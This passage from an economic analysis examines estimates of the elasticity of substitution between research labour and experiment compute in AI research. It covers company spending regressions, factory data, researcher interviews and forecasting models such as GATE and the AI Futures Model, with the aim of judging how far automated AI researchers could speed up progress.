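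Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects economic growth, uses a default rho of −0.65, which is a sigma of 0.61. This is the elasticity between labour on different tasks, such as those that AI has automated and those that people still do. Epoch AI based it on the long-run US range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour, converting both ends to rho and averaging them. The exact average is −0.69, or a sigma of 0.59. Averaging the two sigmas directly would have given 0.66. Users can choose any rho from −5 to −0.2, which is a sigma between 0.17 and 0.83.

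GATE has no elasticity between research labour and experiment compute, because it measures the input to software research in dollars. Its default of $5 billion a year comes from 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each, on the grounds that researchers' effort was the main source of better algorithms. This figure leaves out experiment compute, which probably accounts for more than half of research spending at the leading laboratories. The model therefore can't be used to test whether a shortage of experiment compute would hold back software progress, and its default elasticity of 0.61 is not evidence about AI research.

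### From factories to laboratories

Forethought doubts that a sigma from factory data applies to AI research. One reason is that the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold in the data. The differences that local wages explain are even smaller, because at a sigma of 0.5, doubling wages would raise capital per worker by less than 50%. The census doesn't show how a factory would perform with a thousand times as much labour per machine.

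Sigma could be lower or higher outside the range of the data. In Oberfield and Raval's formula, an industry's sigma falls towards that of a single plant, 0.3 to 0.5, as labour becomes extremely cheap. Wages would then be a tiny part of every plant's costs, so plants would hardly differ in capital's share, and customers would have little reason to switch between them. The exception would be a plant that needed no capital, because its costs would keep falling with wages and it could eventually take most of the market. The equivalent in AI would be research that needs no experiments, so the outcome at very high levels of labour depends on whether such research exists and how much progress it allows.

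Forethought also argues that sigma is higher in the long run. It cites a hypothesis from the economist Charles Jones, which *Appropriate Technology and Balanced Growth* (León-Ledesma and Satchi, 2016) describes in more detail. In Jones's model, each production method works with a fixed, or nearly fixed, ratio of capital to labour. Suppose a factory's method is suited to one worker per machine. Extra workers are useless at first, but the factory can later adopt a method that uses three per machine. Sigma is close to zero while the factory keeps its old method, and higher once it can switch.

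The long-run value of sigma depends on which methods are available. Jones obtains a sigma of exactly 1 by assuming that each new method's labour efficiency and capital efficiency are drawn independently from Pareto distributions, in which a few values are extremely large. León-Ledesma and Satchi let firms choose from a continuous range of methods that trade off the efficiency of one input against that of the other. In their model, if changing methods is costly, sigma is always higher in the long run than in the short run, but it reaches 1 only for a particular shape of this trade-off.

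A laboratory might adapt in a similar way. Today's research methods suit a few thousand people with a great many chips. With far more labour, the laboratory could develop methods that put more analysis into each experiment and so need fewer experiments. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could make this change in days or weeks, whereas an industry would take years or decades. If so, the long-run sigma would apply almost from the start.

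That conclusion assumes that only thinking time delays the change. But new research methods also have to be tested, which would use the same scarce compute. For example, to check that experiments that use less compute still give reliable results, researchers have to train some large models. AI researchers might propose thousands of new methods in a day and then have to wait for enough compute to test them.

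The factory data also give less support for a long-run sigma of 1 than Forethought's argument suggests. The wage differences that Oberfield and Raval use are persistent, with a correlation of 0.93 between 1990 and 2000. Plants therefore had years to adapt, but sigma was still only 0.3 to 0.5. When Oberfield and Raval followed individual plants over time, sigma rose from 0.21 in the short run to 0.34 in the long run. These estimates leave out technologies that inventors might develop for the whole country in response to higher wages. In the paper's model, including such inventions moves a sigma below 1 closer to 1 but never above it.

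Economists often use a sigma of 1 for long-run growth because labour's share of national income has been much steadier over long periods than over short ones. A sigma of 1 would keep the share constant in a competitive economy. León-Ledesma and Satchi note that a lower sigma could also keep it constant if all technical progress made labour rather than capital more efficient, but they find that assumption hard to justify. The share has also become less steady. In US manufacturing, it fell from about 0.73 in 1970 to 0.55 in 2011.

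A stronger objection is that AI laboratories differ from factories. A laboratory can often learn what it needs from a small training run, but a factory can't fill its orders with miniature versions of its product. Forethought adds that optimising every part of a laboratory's software could save far more than similar improvements in a factory. Research labour can also increase what each chip accomplishes, whereas extra workers on an assembly line may have to wait for a machine. These differences are a good reason to expect a higher sigma in AI research, but they don't determine how much higher it should be.

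Epoch AI would reply that even weak evidence from other industries is a reasonable starting point. Its post acknowledges that AI research could be unusual, with a sigma of 1 or more, but says that this shouldn't be the default assumption. Estimates from other industries support that caution. Most of Oberfield and Raval's plant-level estimates for individual industries in 1987 lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and Knoblach and colleagues found that most industry estimates do not differ significantly from the figure for the whole US economy. If sigma were often above 1 in some industries, there would be less reason to expect a low value in a new one.

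Epoch AI also notes that software libraries and laboratory equipment have already automated much of researchers' work without dramatically accelerating science, which suggests that the remaining tasks hold progress back. Epoch AI acknowledges in its post that this is evidence about substitution between research tasks, not between labour and experiments. The observation is also dated, since the post appeared before OpenAI reported a 100-fold rise in the share of research compute it used for coding.

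These arguments justify starting from a sigma below 1 and allowing for a higher value than in manufacturing, but 0.5 shouldn't be treated as a measurement of AI research. Such a measurement requires evidence from the laboratories themselves, which Whitfill and Wu looked for in data from four AI companies.

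## What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu estimate sigma from how much compute and labour AI companies buy as prices change. In the CES model, a laboratory that minimises its costs chooses K/L = [a/(1 − a) × w/r]^σ, where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Taking logarithms gives

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + σ ln[a/(1 − a)]

The last term is constant as long as sigma and the compute weight stay the same. On a graph of ln(K/L) against ln(w/r), the laboratory's choices then lie on a straight line with slope sigma. The method does not require a measure of research output, which is useful because nobody has a good one.

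Multiplying K/L by r/w gives the ratio of spending on compute to spending on wages, which is proportional to (w/r)^(σ − 1). The table shows what happens if wages rise a hundredfold relative to the price of compute.

| Sigma | Compute per researcher | Compute spending relative to wages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | falls 100-fold |
| 0.5 | rises 10-fold | falls 10-fold |
| 1 | rises 100-fold | unchanged |
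| 2 | rises 10,000-fold | rises 100-fold |

If sigma were 0.5, a laboratory that spent equally on compute and researchers before the price change would spend only 9% of its research budget on compute afterwards. OpenAI's estimated compute share of 64% in 2025 would imply a share of about 95% before the change. Such a high share seems implausible for the small research groups of a decade ago, so a sigma of 0.5 looks doubtful if K is simply the amount of computing.

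### Data from four companies

Whitfill and Wu's data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Their regressions use 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the years they list add up to 25. They convert all prices to 2023 dollars.

Headcounts come from PitchBook, a business data provider, and include operations and product staff as well as researchers. Including the other staff causes no bias if researchers' share of the total stayed constant. Whitfill and Wu also assume that AI systems contributed no research labour before 2025.

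The best wage data come from financial statements, which give total staff spending at DeepMind from 2014 to 2023 and at OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. These statements cover 13 observations, fewer than half of the total. Whitfill and Wu estimate the other wages from job postings, news reports and salary websites, using the pay of mid-level research scientists and assuming that salary makes up 40% of total pay.

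They calculate the price of compute by dividing the rental price of the chips each company was probably using that year by the number of operations those chips can perform. They had to guess the exact mix of chips.

Experiment compute is the least reliably measured variable, because no company publishes it. For each company, Whitfill and Wu add up Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used to train that year's models, and carry over the previous year's figure if the company released no major model. They divide the result by three for every company and year, because The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024.

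### Two opposite results

Whitfill and Wu fit two versions of the model. In the first, the inputs are labour and raw compute, as in the equation above. The second replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments. The size of these experiments is a fixed fraction of the size of current training runs, so each one takes more compute as companies train larger models.

If T is training compute and each experiment uses T/x, a laboratory can run E = xK/T experiments, at a price of rT/x each. Replacing K and r in the estimating equation with E and this price gives

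ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T + constant

The value of x affects only the constant. If results carry over from experiments a thousandth the size of a training run, x is 1,000, but the estimate of sigma is the same as if x were 1.

Both regressions allow for permanent differences between companies. The estimate of sigma is 2.58 (standard error 0.34) with raw compute and −0.10 (standard error 0.18) with near-frontier experiments. A negative sigma is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would make labour and near-frontier experiments perfect complements. The first estimate therefore implies that adding labour alone would raise research effort without limit, while the second implies that it would have little effect.

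Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with different samples and methods. The standard errors are in parentheses.

| Sample or method | Observations | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
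| Adjusted compute price | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The near-frontier estimates stay close to zero or below it, but the raw-compute estimates vary more. Whitfill and Wu describe the results with adjusted compute prices as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, while 2.58 is above it. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 would give a labour limit of about 325, but it is close enough to 1 that there may be no limit.

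The adjustment treats better algorithms as a fall in the price of compute and assumes that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months. If better algorithms let each chip do more research, the quantity of compute needs the same adjustment as its price, but the table's note mentions only a price adjustment. The drop from 2.58 to 0.89 suggests that algorithms account for about 65% of the growth in the adjusted price ratio. Adding the same growth to compute per researcher would raise the estimate by about 0.65, to roughly 1.5. This calculation is approximate because it assumes that all the variables grew steadily.

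### Why the choice of input reverses the result

Both versions use the same spending data but differ over whether research compute has become cheaper or more expensive. Suppose wages stay the same while the price of compute falls tenfold, compute per researcher rises a hundredfold and training runs grow a thousandfold. A laboratory's compute spending per researcher then rises tenfold.

Measured in raw compute, the relative price fell tenfold and the laboratory used a hundred times as much compute per researcher. It spent more on an input that became cheaper, so sigma is 2. If the input is instead near-frontier experiments, each one needs a thousand times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs a hundred times as much. That hundredfold rise in relative price reduced the number of experiments per researcher only tenfold, so sigma is 0.5.

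Useful experiments might have to grow, but less than training runs do. Sigma would not necessarily fall between the two estimates in that case. If experiments had to grow only tenfold in the example, their price would not change, yet the laboratory would run ten times as many per researcher. No finite sigma could explain that, so the cause would have to be something other than prices. Averaging the two estimates, which gives 1.24, therefore makes no sense.

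Whitfill and Wu's estimates don't support a sigma of 0.5 either. Whitfill and Wu also calculate larger standard errors that allow for errors in the data, 0.66 for the raw-compute estimate and 0.42 for the near-frontier one. These give approximate 95% confidence intervals of 1.3 to 3.9 and −0.9 to 0.7. A sigma of 0.5 is well outside the first interval. The second includes 0.5, but it also includes 0 and 0.7. With equal weights, unlimited labour would not raise research effort at all if sigma were 0, but would raise it fivefold if sigma were 0.7. With the smaller standard errors, even the near-frontier result rules out 0.5, though such errors are unreliable with only four companies.

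### The fixed ratio of research to training compute

The assumption that experiment compute is always a third of training compute is especially damaging to the near-frontier estimate, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

Since K is T/3, ln(K/L) equals ln T − ln L − ln 3. The regression already controls for ln T, so only headcount (L) is left to explain. The estimate of −0.10 means that, for a given amount of training compute, headcount was about 0.1% higher when wages were 1% higher relative to the price of compute. Training compute is on both sides of the equation, so the fact that the regression explains 98% of the variation in compute per researcher doesn't show that the model is good.

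Error in measuring training compute also weakens an argument for preferring the near-frontier version. Whitfill and Wu note that if the raw-compute version were correct, controlling for training compute shouldn't change the estimate, but adding this control changes the estimate from 2.58 to −0.10. However, any measurement error enters both ln(K/L) and the control, so the estimate would change even if raw compute were the right input.

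Later evidence casts doubt on the ratio. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, measured by cost. All other work would therefore have used about nine times as much compute as final training, rather than a third as much. The $3 billion that OpenAI reported as training compute probably included many experiments, and Epoch AI notes that nobody outside the company knows how it separates the two categories.

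A ratio that is wrong by the same factor everywhere would not affect the estimates, because the constant would absorb the factor. The same is true of errors in the level of training compute, which seem to be very large. Critics calculated that the method values OpenAI's research compute in 2023 and 2024 at about $30 million, whereas OpenAI reportedly spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. But errors this large are unlikely to have stayed constant while the companies grew from small research groups into businesses with billions of dollars in revenue.

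A change in the ratio could alter the estimates a great deal. If the laboratory's experiment compute in the example above had grown ten times as much as the fixed ratio implies, the estimates would be 3 with raw compute and 0 with near-frontier experiments, instead of 2 and 0.5. If it had grown a tenth as much, both would be exactly 1, because compute spending would have stayed constant relative to wages. The conflict between the two results therefore depends on a rise in compute's share of research spending, and Whitfill and Wu have no direct data on that share over time.

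### Other causes of rising compute spending

Even with perfect data, compute per researcher could rise for reasons other than prices. In an example from Whitfill and Wu, an advance that makes researchers more productive could raise their pay and also let each of them use more compute, which would look like substitution. This is a form of simultaneity, in which the same events affect both prices and quantities.

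To deal with this, they use the local wage for skilled workers as an instrument, a variable that affects AI salaries but should not otherwise affect the mix of inputs. Using it hardly changes the results. The instrument strongly predicts the price ratio in the raw-compute regression, with an F-statistic of 125, but in the near-frontier regression the F-statistic is 9.9, just below the usual threshold of 10. The F-statistic of 125 may also be misleading, because local wages, AI salaries and computing per dollar have all risen over time and the regressions do not control for the year. Oberfield and Raval avoided this problem by comparing factories in different places at the same time.

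Over the same decade, AI companies also learned that larger models trained on more data perform predictably better. That could have raised the compute weight, a, which the estimating equation treats as constant. At a sigma of 0.5, compute spending should fall tenfold relative to spending on wages when wages rise a hundredfold relative to the price of compute. If the ratio of compute spending to wage spending stayed the same, sigma could still be 0.5, but only if a/(1 − a) had risen a hundredfold. The near-frontier version is one explanation of why compute might have become more important.

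Critics have also questioned whether AI companies minimise costs as the method assumes. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown so quickly since 2021 that their hiring may be limited mainly by how many people they can train and manage, rather than by wages. They would then have fewer researchers per chip than they want. Because this growth came late in the period, when compute was cheapest, the shortage would bias the raw-compute estimate upwards. Adding the previous year's headcount to the regression could partly correct for this.

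Compute prices are uncertain for similar reasons. Large customers get discounts, and some compute came through partnerships such as Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic, so rental prices may not reflect what AI companies paid. Since the release of ChatGPT, the companies have also had commercial reasons to buy chips, and they may be accumulating compute to use with automated researchers later.

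Stock pay is another source of bias. Whitfill and Wu assume that salary is always 40% of total pay, but Sevilla and colleagues estimate that stock made up more than three-quarters of research pay at OpenAI in 2025. If stock's share grew during the period, total pay rose more than Whitfill and Wu estimate. The same rise in compute per researcher would then correspond to a larger change in relative prices, which implies a lower sigma.

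Estimates of how much each input adds to output give a rough check on whether AI companies minimise costs. One critic guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise output by 50%, while doubling its chips would raise it by 18%. If so, a cost-minimising company should spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on compute, but OpenAI reportedly spent $0.70 on salaries for every $1 of research compute in 2024. The guess may be wrong, and the salary figure excludes stock. But if the gap is real, the companies' spending can't be used to infer the elasticity of substitution until someone explains why they don't hire more people.

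Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now describe the 2025 findings as inconclusive, citing poor data and uncertainty about whether larger training runs increase the need for experiment compute. The company data do not resolve that uncertainty, so the estimates are not evidence for or against a strong compute bottleneck.

### A decade of rising compute per researcher

Critics of Davidson's analysis for Forethought argue against low values of sigma without relying on a regression. They say that compute per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude, yet neither input ever became useless for lack of the other. According to figures Cunningham and colleagues collected, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, or at least a millionfold in ten years. If experiment compute grew as quickly and research labour grew a thousandfold, compute per researcher has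 risen at least a thousandfold.

With a sigma of 0.5 and equal weights on labour and compute today, doubling the number of researchers ten years ago would have raised research effort by only 0.05%, because there was so little compute per researcher. Yet companies were competing to hire researchers at the time. With a sigma of 0.83, the same doubling would have raised research effort by 14%, which is more plausible.

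A large change in the ratio of compute to labour doesn't by itself show that sigma is high, because relative prices also changed. Unless compute and labour are perfect complements, companies will use more compute per researcher as compute gets cheaper. But if sigma were 0.5, compute would have to become a million times cheaper relative to labour for compute per researcher to rise a thousandfold. With the raw-compute estimate of 2.58, it would have to become about 15 times cheaper.

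The objection is therefore strong against a sigma of 0.5 for raw compute, but weaker if the relevant input is near-frontier experiments. The number of these experiments may have stayed roughly constant, or even fallen, as training runs grew. If it stayed constant and research labour rose only tenfold, after allowing for duplicated work and less able recruits, the ratio of labour to experiments also rose tenfold. At a sigma of 0.5, compute's share of research spending would then have risen from about 9% to 50%. Researchers could test that prediction against the companies' early accounts.

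Another version of the objection is that it would be a suspicious coincidence if labour stopped helping just at the level today's laboratories have reached. With equal weights and a sigma of 0.5, a laboratory with a tenth of today's labour would have 18% of today's research effort, so labour has been very useful up to now. Ten times today's labour would raise research effort by only 82%. Cost minimisation could explain the coincidence. A laboratory with far too few researchers for its chips would hire more, and one with far too many would buy chips, so laboratories that can choose their inputs freely should end up with a mix in which both still matter. This explanation is weaker if, as the critics also say, laboratories are far from the cheapest mix.

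### Dividing chips between AI researchers and experiments

AI researchers offer another way to test sigma, because a laboratory can move chips between them and experiments. Suppose that AI systems supply all the research labour. Let M be the compute that runs them and b the amount of labour per unit of that compute, so L = bM. A unit of labour then costs 1/b units of compute, which means that w/r equals 1/b. Substituting this into the spending ratio gives

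M/K = [(1 − a)/a]^σ × b^(σ − 1)

As AI labour gets cheaper, b rises. If sigma is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the laboratory moves chips from AI researchers to experiments. At a sigma of 0.5, a hundredfold rise in b cuts the ratio of AI-researcher compute to experiment compute to a tenth of its previous value. The laboratory still gets more labour, because each chip supplies much more of it. At a sigma of 1 the split doesn't change, and above 1 the laboratory moves chips from experiments to AI researchers.

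If AI labour is a perfect substitute for human labour, a laboratory with human researchers uses no AI labour while it takes too much compute. Once AI labour becomes worth using, its share of compute must rise from zero at any sigma. In the next table, the human workforce and total research compute both equal 1 and have equal weights. The first column gives the AI labour that all of the laboratory's research compute could supply, as a multiple of the human workforce.

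| AI labour available (b) | AI researchers' share of compute, sigma 0.5 | Sigma 1 | Sigma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 17% | 38% | 75% |
| 100 | 8% | 50% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 50% | over 99% |

At a sigma of 0.5, the share rises to a peak of about 17% when b is near 6, and then falls. With a compute weight of 0.64, the peak would be 11%. An early rise in the share is therefore weak evidence about sigma. If the share kept rising well beyond these levels as AI labour got cheaper, that would be evidence against a sigma of 0.5.

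The available data cover only the beginning of this process. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announced a new family of models, reports that internal coding inference grew 100-fold as a share of research compute in six months. Since no share can exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. If it started at 0.1%, it reached 10%, which is below the peak in the table for a sigma of 0.5. If it started at 0.5%, it reached half of research compute, which would be hard to reconcile with a sigma of 0.5. The growth rate alone can't distinguish between these two starting shares.

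OpenAI also reports in the announcement that AI agents' use of tokens (the units of text that models process) within the company grew about 22-fold in the same period. That is much less than 100-fold, perhaps because newer models used more compute per token, or because the token figure also covers teams outside research. OpenAI cautions that such figures do not measure research progress.

Total compute was also growing during this period. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. When compute grows faster than the human workforce, labour becomes scarcer relative to compute, so a laboratory has a reason to use a larger share of its chips to run AI researchers, even if their cost does not change.

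A more serious problem is that the AI systems also gained new abilities, whereas the calculation above assumes that AI labour becomes cheaper while the range of work it can do stays the same. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, scored 68% on an internal test of debugging research systems, compared with 50% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. During internal testing of GPT-5.6, average daily token output per active researcher was more than twice the highest level seen with GPT-5.5.

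When a model becomes able to do work that only people could do before, a laboratory will use it more, whatever the value of sigma. For example, if an AI system learns to diagnose failed training runs, the laboratory may run thousands of copies. Compute spending on AI researchers would rise because AI had taken over another task, even if labour and experiments were strong complements. Isolating sigma would require observing a laboratory where AI labour became cheaper but the AI's abilities stayed the same.

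Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams randomised amounts of research labour and experiment compute, though they acknowledge this would be expensive. Using AI labour instead of people would cost less. It could also remove the effect of new abilities if every team used the same model and only the amount of inference varied. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

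## What researchers expect from unlimited labour

Spending data leave sigma almost unconstrained, so some forecasters ask researchers directly. How much faster would progress be with unlimited labour and today's experiment compute? The answer, M, is an estimate of the labour limit. Solving the formula for that limit for sigma gives

σ = ln M / (ln M + ln(1/a))

where a is the compute weight.

| Expected speed-up from unlimited labour | Sigma if a = 0.5 | Sigma if a = 2/3 |
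|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 10 times | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 30 times | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 100 times | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Even a rough estimate of the limit narrows sigma down, since raising the limit from 10 to 30 raises sigma by only 0.06 if the weights are equal. Converting the limit to sigma adds no information about the limit, but it gives estimates for the finite amounts of labour that a laboratory might have. With equal weights, a limit of 10 implies that ten times the labour would speed up research 2.6 times, and a hundred times the labour 4.8 times.

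A second question removes the need to assume a weight: how much faster would progress be with unlimited compute and today's researchers? Compute and labour play symmetrical roles in the CES formula, so the limit for compute has 1 − a where the limit for labour has a. Raising each limit to the power rho gives back the two weights, which sum to 1:

(labour answer)^ρ + (compute answer)^ρ = 1

If a researcher answers that unlimited labour and unlimited compute would each speed up progress 10 times, the compute weight is 0.5 and sigma is 0.77. If the labour answer stays at 10 but the compute answer is 100, the weight is 0.62 and sigma is 0.83. If the compute answer is only 3, the weight is 0.37 and sigma is 0.70.

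Researchers' answers about unlimited labour and unlimited compute also test whether a CES function fits their views. In a CES function, progress is limited in both cases if sigma is below 1, and in neither case otherwise. Some researchers might think that unlimited compute would allow unlimited progress, for example through brute-force search, but that unlimited labour would not, and no CES function fits that view.

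### Is a low limit believable?

Tom Davidson's analysis for Forethought uses this method to argue against low values of sigma. He asks how much faster algorithms would improve if trillions of superintelligent researchers arrived today. He finds a speed-up of less than 10 times implausible and doubts one of less than 30 times. With equal weights, those thresholds correspond to rho values of about −0.3 and −0.2. He concludes that rho most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts sigma between 0.83 and 1. He ranks this argument roughly second in importance among his seven reasons for discounting economists' estimates.

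He bases his view on conversations with AI researchers and on his list of ways to save compute, such as running smaller experiments. Independent savings multiply, which helps his case. Four that each made compute go 1.8 times as far would together make it go more than 10 times as far. But the savings may overlap. For example, if researchers choose their experiments better, fewer of them will be worth stopping early.

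The thought experiment also raises both the number of researchers and their intelligence far above today's levels. If unlimited researchers of today's ability would double the pace of progress, and superintelligent ones would also learn ten times as much from each experiment, the answer to Davidson's question would be 20, even with a sigma of 0.5. His argument is therefore better evidence about what superintelligent AI could do with fixed compute than about the elasticity between the amount of labour and compute.

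A sceptic can also accept the low limit, a position Forethought considers viable and worth more work. Nobody has observed research with unlimited labour, so no direct evidence supports the feeling that it must be more than twice as fast. A sceptic would have to explain why the savings on Davidson's list are small, for instance because good researchers already make most of them.

Davidson also cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. If compute stayed the same and talent were equivalent to more labour, unlimited labour would have to speed up progress more than sixfold, which requires a sigma above 0.72 with equal weights. But talented researchers may be valuable because they choose better experiments, which would raise research effort at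 any sigma. The survey is therefore clearer evidence for a high return to talent than for a high sigma.

### Five interviews about a 900-fold workforce

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports more detailed answers from five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. In interviews in March 2024, they imagined that 30 digital copies replaced each employee at their company and that each copy thought 30 times as fast as a person. This would multiply research labour by 900. The company would have enough extra compute to run the copies, and its compute for experiments and training would keep growing at the usual rate.

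The table uses each person's answer for the shortest period they discussed. The last column gives the sigma at which 900 times the labour would produce that speed-up, assuming equal weights and fixed compute.

| Researcher | Progress with automation | Speed-up | Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years' worth in 2 years | 1.5 times | 0.37 |
| 2 | 5 years' worth in 18 months | 3.3 times | 0.64 |
| 3 | 60 years' worth in 3 years | 20 times | 0.93 |
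| 4 | 3 years' worth in 0.3 years | 10 times | 0.83 |
| 5 | 3 years' worth in 1 year | 3 times | 0.62 |

The median speed-up, 3.3, is well below the 10 that Davidson considers a minimum. Some researchers accept the sceptic's position. One said that experiments were already waiting for compute, so extra labour would not speed things up enormously. Another thought that even near-optimal experiment design would not be much better than what competent researchers already do.

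However, the table probably understates sigma if the researchers took the question literally. Three years of ordinary progress benefit from three years of growth in chips and staff, whereas a company that makes the same progress in one year has only one year of growth. If research effort would have tripled every year anyway, as Cunningham and colleagues assume for recent years, total effort over three years would be 13 times the first year's. Automation would then have to raise research effort 13-fold to produce three years' progress in one, which implies a sigma of 0.87 instead of 0.62. Larger training runs also contribute to ordinary progress, and extra researchers can't speed up that part. It is unclear whether any of the five made such a calculation or just guessed how much faster research would feel.

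The researchers disagreed most about how much faster experiments would be if the company ran them at smaller scale wherever possible. Researcher 1 estimated a 5% speedup, Researcher 5 put it at 15 to 20%, and Researcher 3 expected a factor of 10. One interviewee pointed out that some methods work only in large models, such as training on human feedback, which works for GPT-4 but may not have improved GPT-2. Better evidence on how informative small experiments are could bring these estimates closer together.

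The estimates are not very internally consistent. Multiplying Researcher 3's lowest figures for fewer bugs, better design, smaller experiments and better use of resources gives a 400-fold speed-up, but the same researcher estimated that overall progress would be 20 times faster. Overlap between the savings could explain some of that gap. Forethought cautions that the interviewees came from its own professional networks and probably represent researchers who expect relatively fast progress.

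### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, builds expected speed-ups into a full forecast of AI progress in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The group's earlier model treated labour as the only input to software progress. Adding experiment compute, one of several changes, by itself delayed the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder by about a year.

In the new model, a CES function combines coding labour and experiment compute into "experiment throughput". Research effort is throughput multiplied by "research taste", the skill of setting research directions and choosing and interpreting experiments. The developers set the throughput parameters by estimating how the pace of research would respond to extreme changes in its inputs, such as unlimited coding labour or a tenth of the experiment compute.

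AI Futures Project's 90% interval for unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times today's pace. If labour and compute have equal weights, this implies a sigma of 0.50 to 0.88, a range that includes both the sceptics' position and Davidson's. These figures are judgements. AI Futures Project bases only some of its model's parameters on data and calls the rest intuitive guesses.

The median value of rho is −0.155, which corresponds to a sigma of 0.87. This sigma applies to coding labour raised to the power 0.5 and compute raised to the power 0.65, powers the model uses to allow for diminishing returns. The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute themselves is 0.91 to 0.93, depending on the mix.

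Those powers, which penalise working in parallel, leave the labour limit unchanged but make it much harder to approach. With an illustrative compute weight of 0.64, the limit is an 18-fold increase in throughput. A hundred times today's coding labour would raise throughput only 2.1-fold, and a million times would raise it 5.7-fold. With a Cobb-Douglas function, which sets sigma to 1, a hundredfold increase in labour would still raise throughput only 2.3-fold. For increases of this size, the assumed penalty for working in parallel slows research far more than the choice of sigma does.

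METR (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's assumption about labour and compute as similar to Cobb-Douglas. The comparison is fair for moderate increases in labour, but a Cobb-Douglas function puts no limit on progress as labour grows. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does use Cobb-Douglas for the two inputs, but limits progress by assuming that AI labour on automated tasks can't make up for a shortage of people on the remaining tasks. If AI can do 90% of the work almost instantly, research labour rises to at most ten times its previous level.

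The limit in the AI Futures Model also applies only to coding. Taste multiplies throughput, so it can raise research effort even when throughput has reached its limit. By default, the model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. Replacing a company of median researchers with AI systems at that level would multiply research effort by 3.7 with the same number of experiments. A forecaster who used the model's sigma but left out taste would underestimate how much AI researchers could contribute.

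Using a CES function for such extreme inputs is questionable. The developers' estimates are about human researchers with much more compute or unlimited help with coding. Superhuman AI researchers might learn to use less compute per experiment, or coordinate better and duplicate less work. The developers agree that the penalty for parallel work should ideally differ between people and AI systems.

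Eli Lifland, one of the developers, adds that a company with abundant labour could move to research that depends less on compute. The model leaves this out, which is partly why Lifland forecasts a somewhat faster takeoff than the model does. Like Davidson, he expects the mix of methods to adapt, so the sigma for today's methods would be too low for the long run.

### Why surveys should ask about large changes

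Cunningham and colleagues propose a survey of research managers, which could replace some of these guesses with answers from people who allocate labour and compute. Asking about doubling both inputs would measure the penalty for larger research programmes. If the pace of progress is proportional to research effort raised to the power λ, doubling both inputs multiplies the pace by 2^λ. Once λ is known, the answers about doubling each input alone determine sigma and the compute weight.

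One can check such answers for complementarity by multiplying the speed-ups from doubling each input alone. If sigma is 1, the product equals the speed-up from doubling both. If the product is smaller, labour and compute are complements, and if it is larger, they are substitutes. This holds for any compute weight and any positive λ.

However, a doubling is too small a change to give a precise estimate of the labour limit. Suppose the weights are equal and λ is 1. If a manager said that doubling labour would make research 1.35 times as fast, the limit would be about 2.4. An answer of 1.40 would imply a limit of about 60, and 1.42 would imply no limit. Few managers could judge the effect of a hypothetical doubling to within 5%.

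Randomised experiments would have the same problem. Suppose that a laboratory gives some teams twice as much labour as others, and that the logarithm of output has a standard deviation of 0.5 among teams with the same resources. Even if the laboratory already knew the compute weight, it would need about 1,100 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a sigma of 0.5 from a sigma of 1. With ten times the labour, output would be multiplied by 1.8 if sigma is 0.5 and by 3.2 if sigma is 1, so 13 teams in each group would be enough.

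A laboratory could run that test by cutting a team's compute tenfold instead of hiring ten times as many people. Under constant returns to scale, a team with a tenth of its usual compute and its usual labour produces a tenth as much as a team with its usual compute and ten times the labour. The cut would therefore reduce output to 18% of its usual level at a sigma of 0.5 and to 32% at a sigma of 1, the same proportional difference as when labour is increased tenfold. It would also free up chips for other teams, although the affected teams would lose most of their output during the test.

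The results could be biased in either direction. A team with few chips could learn from other teams' experiments, which would make compute look less important than it is for the company as a whole. But a short trial would give the team little time to develop methods suited to scarce compute, so it would tend to understate the long-run sigma.

Some researchers have proposed a related trial that would assign compute budgets at random and compare how much the recipients improve algorithms. They also want to test how well algorithms developed in small training runs work in larger ones. This would address the disagreement between the five interviewees more directly than an estimate of sigma. Its main drawback is that checking an algorithm at the largest scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run, so only a few companies could do it.

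### What Anthropic's productivity figures imply

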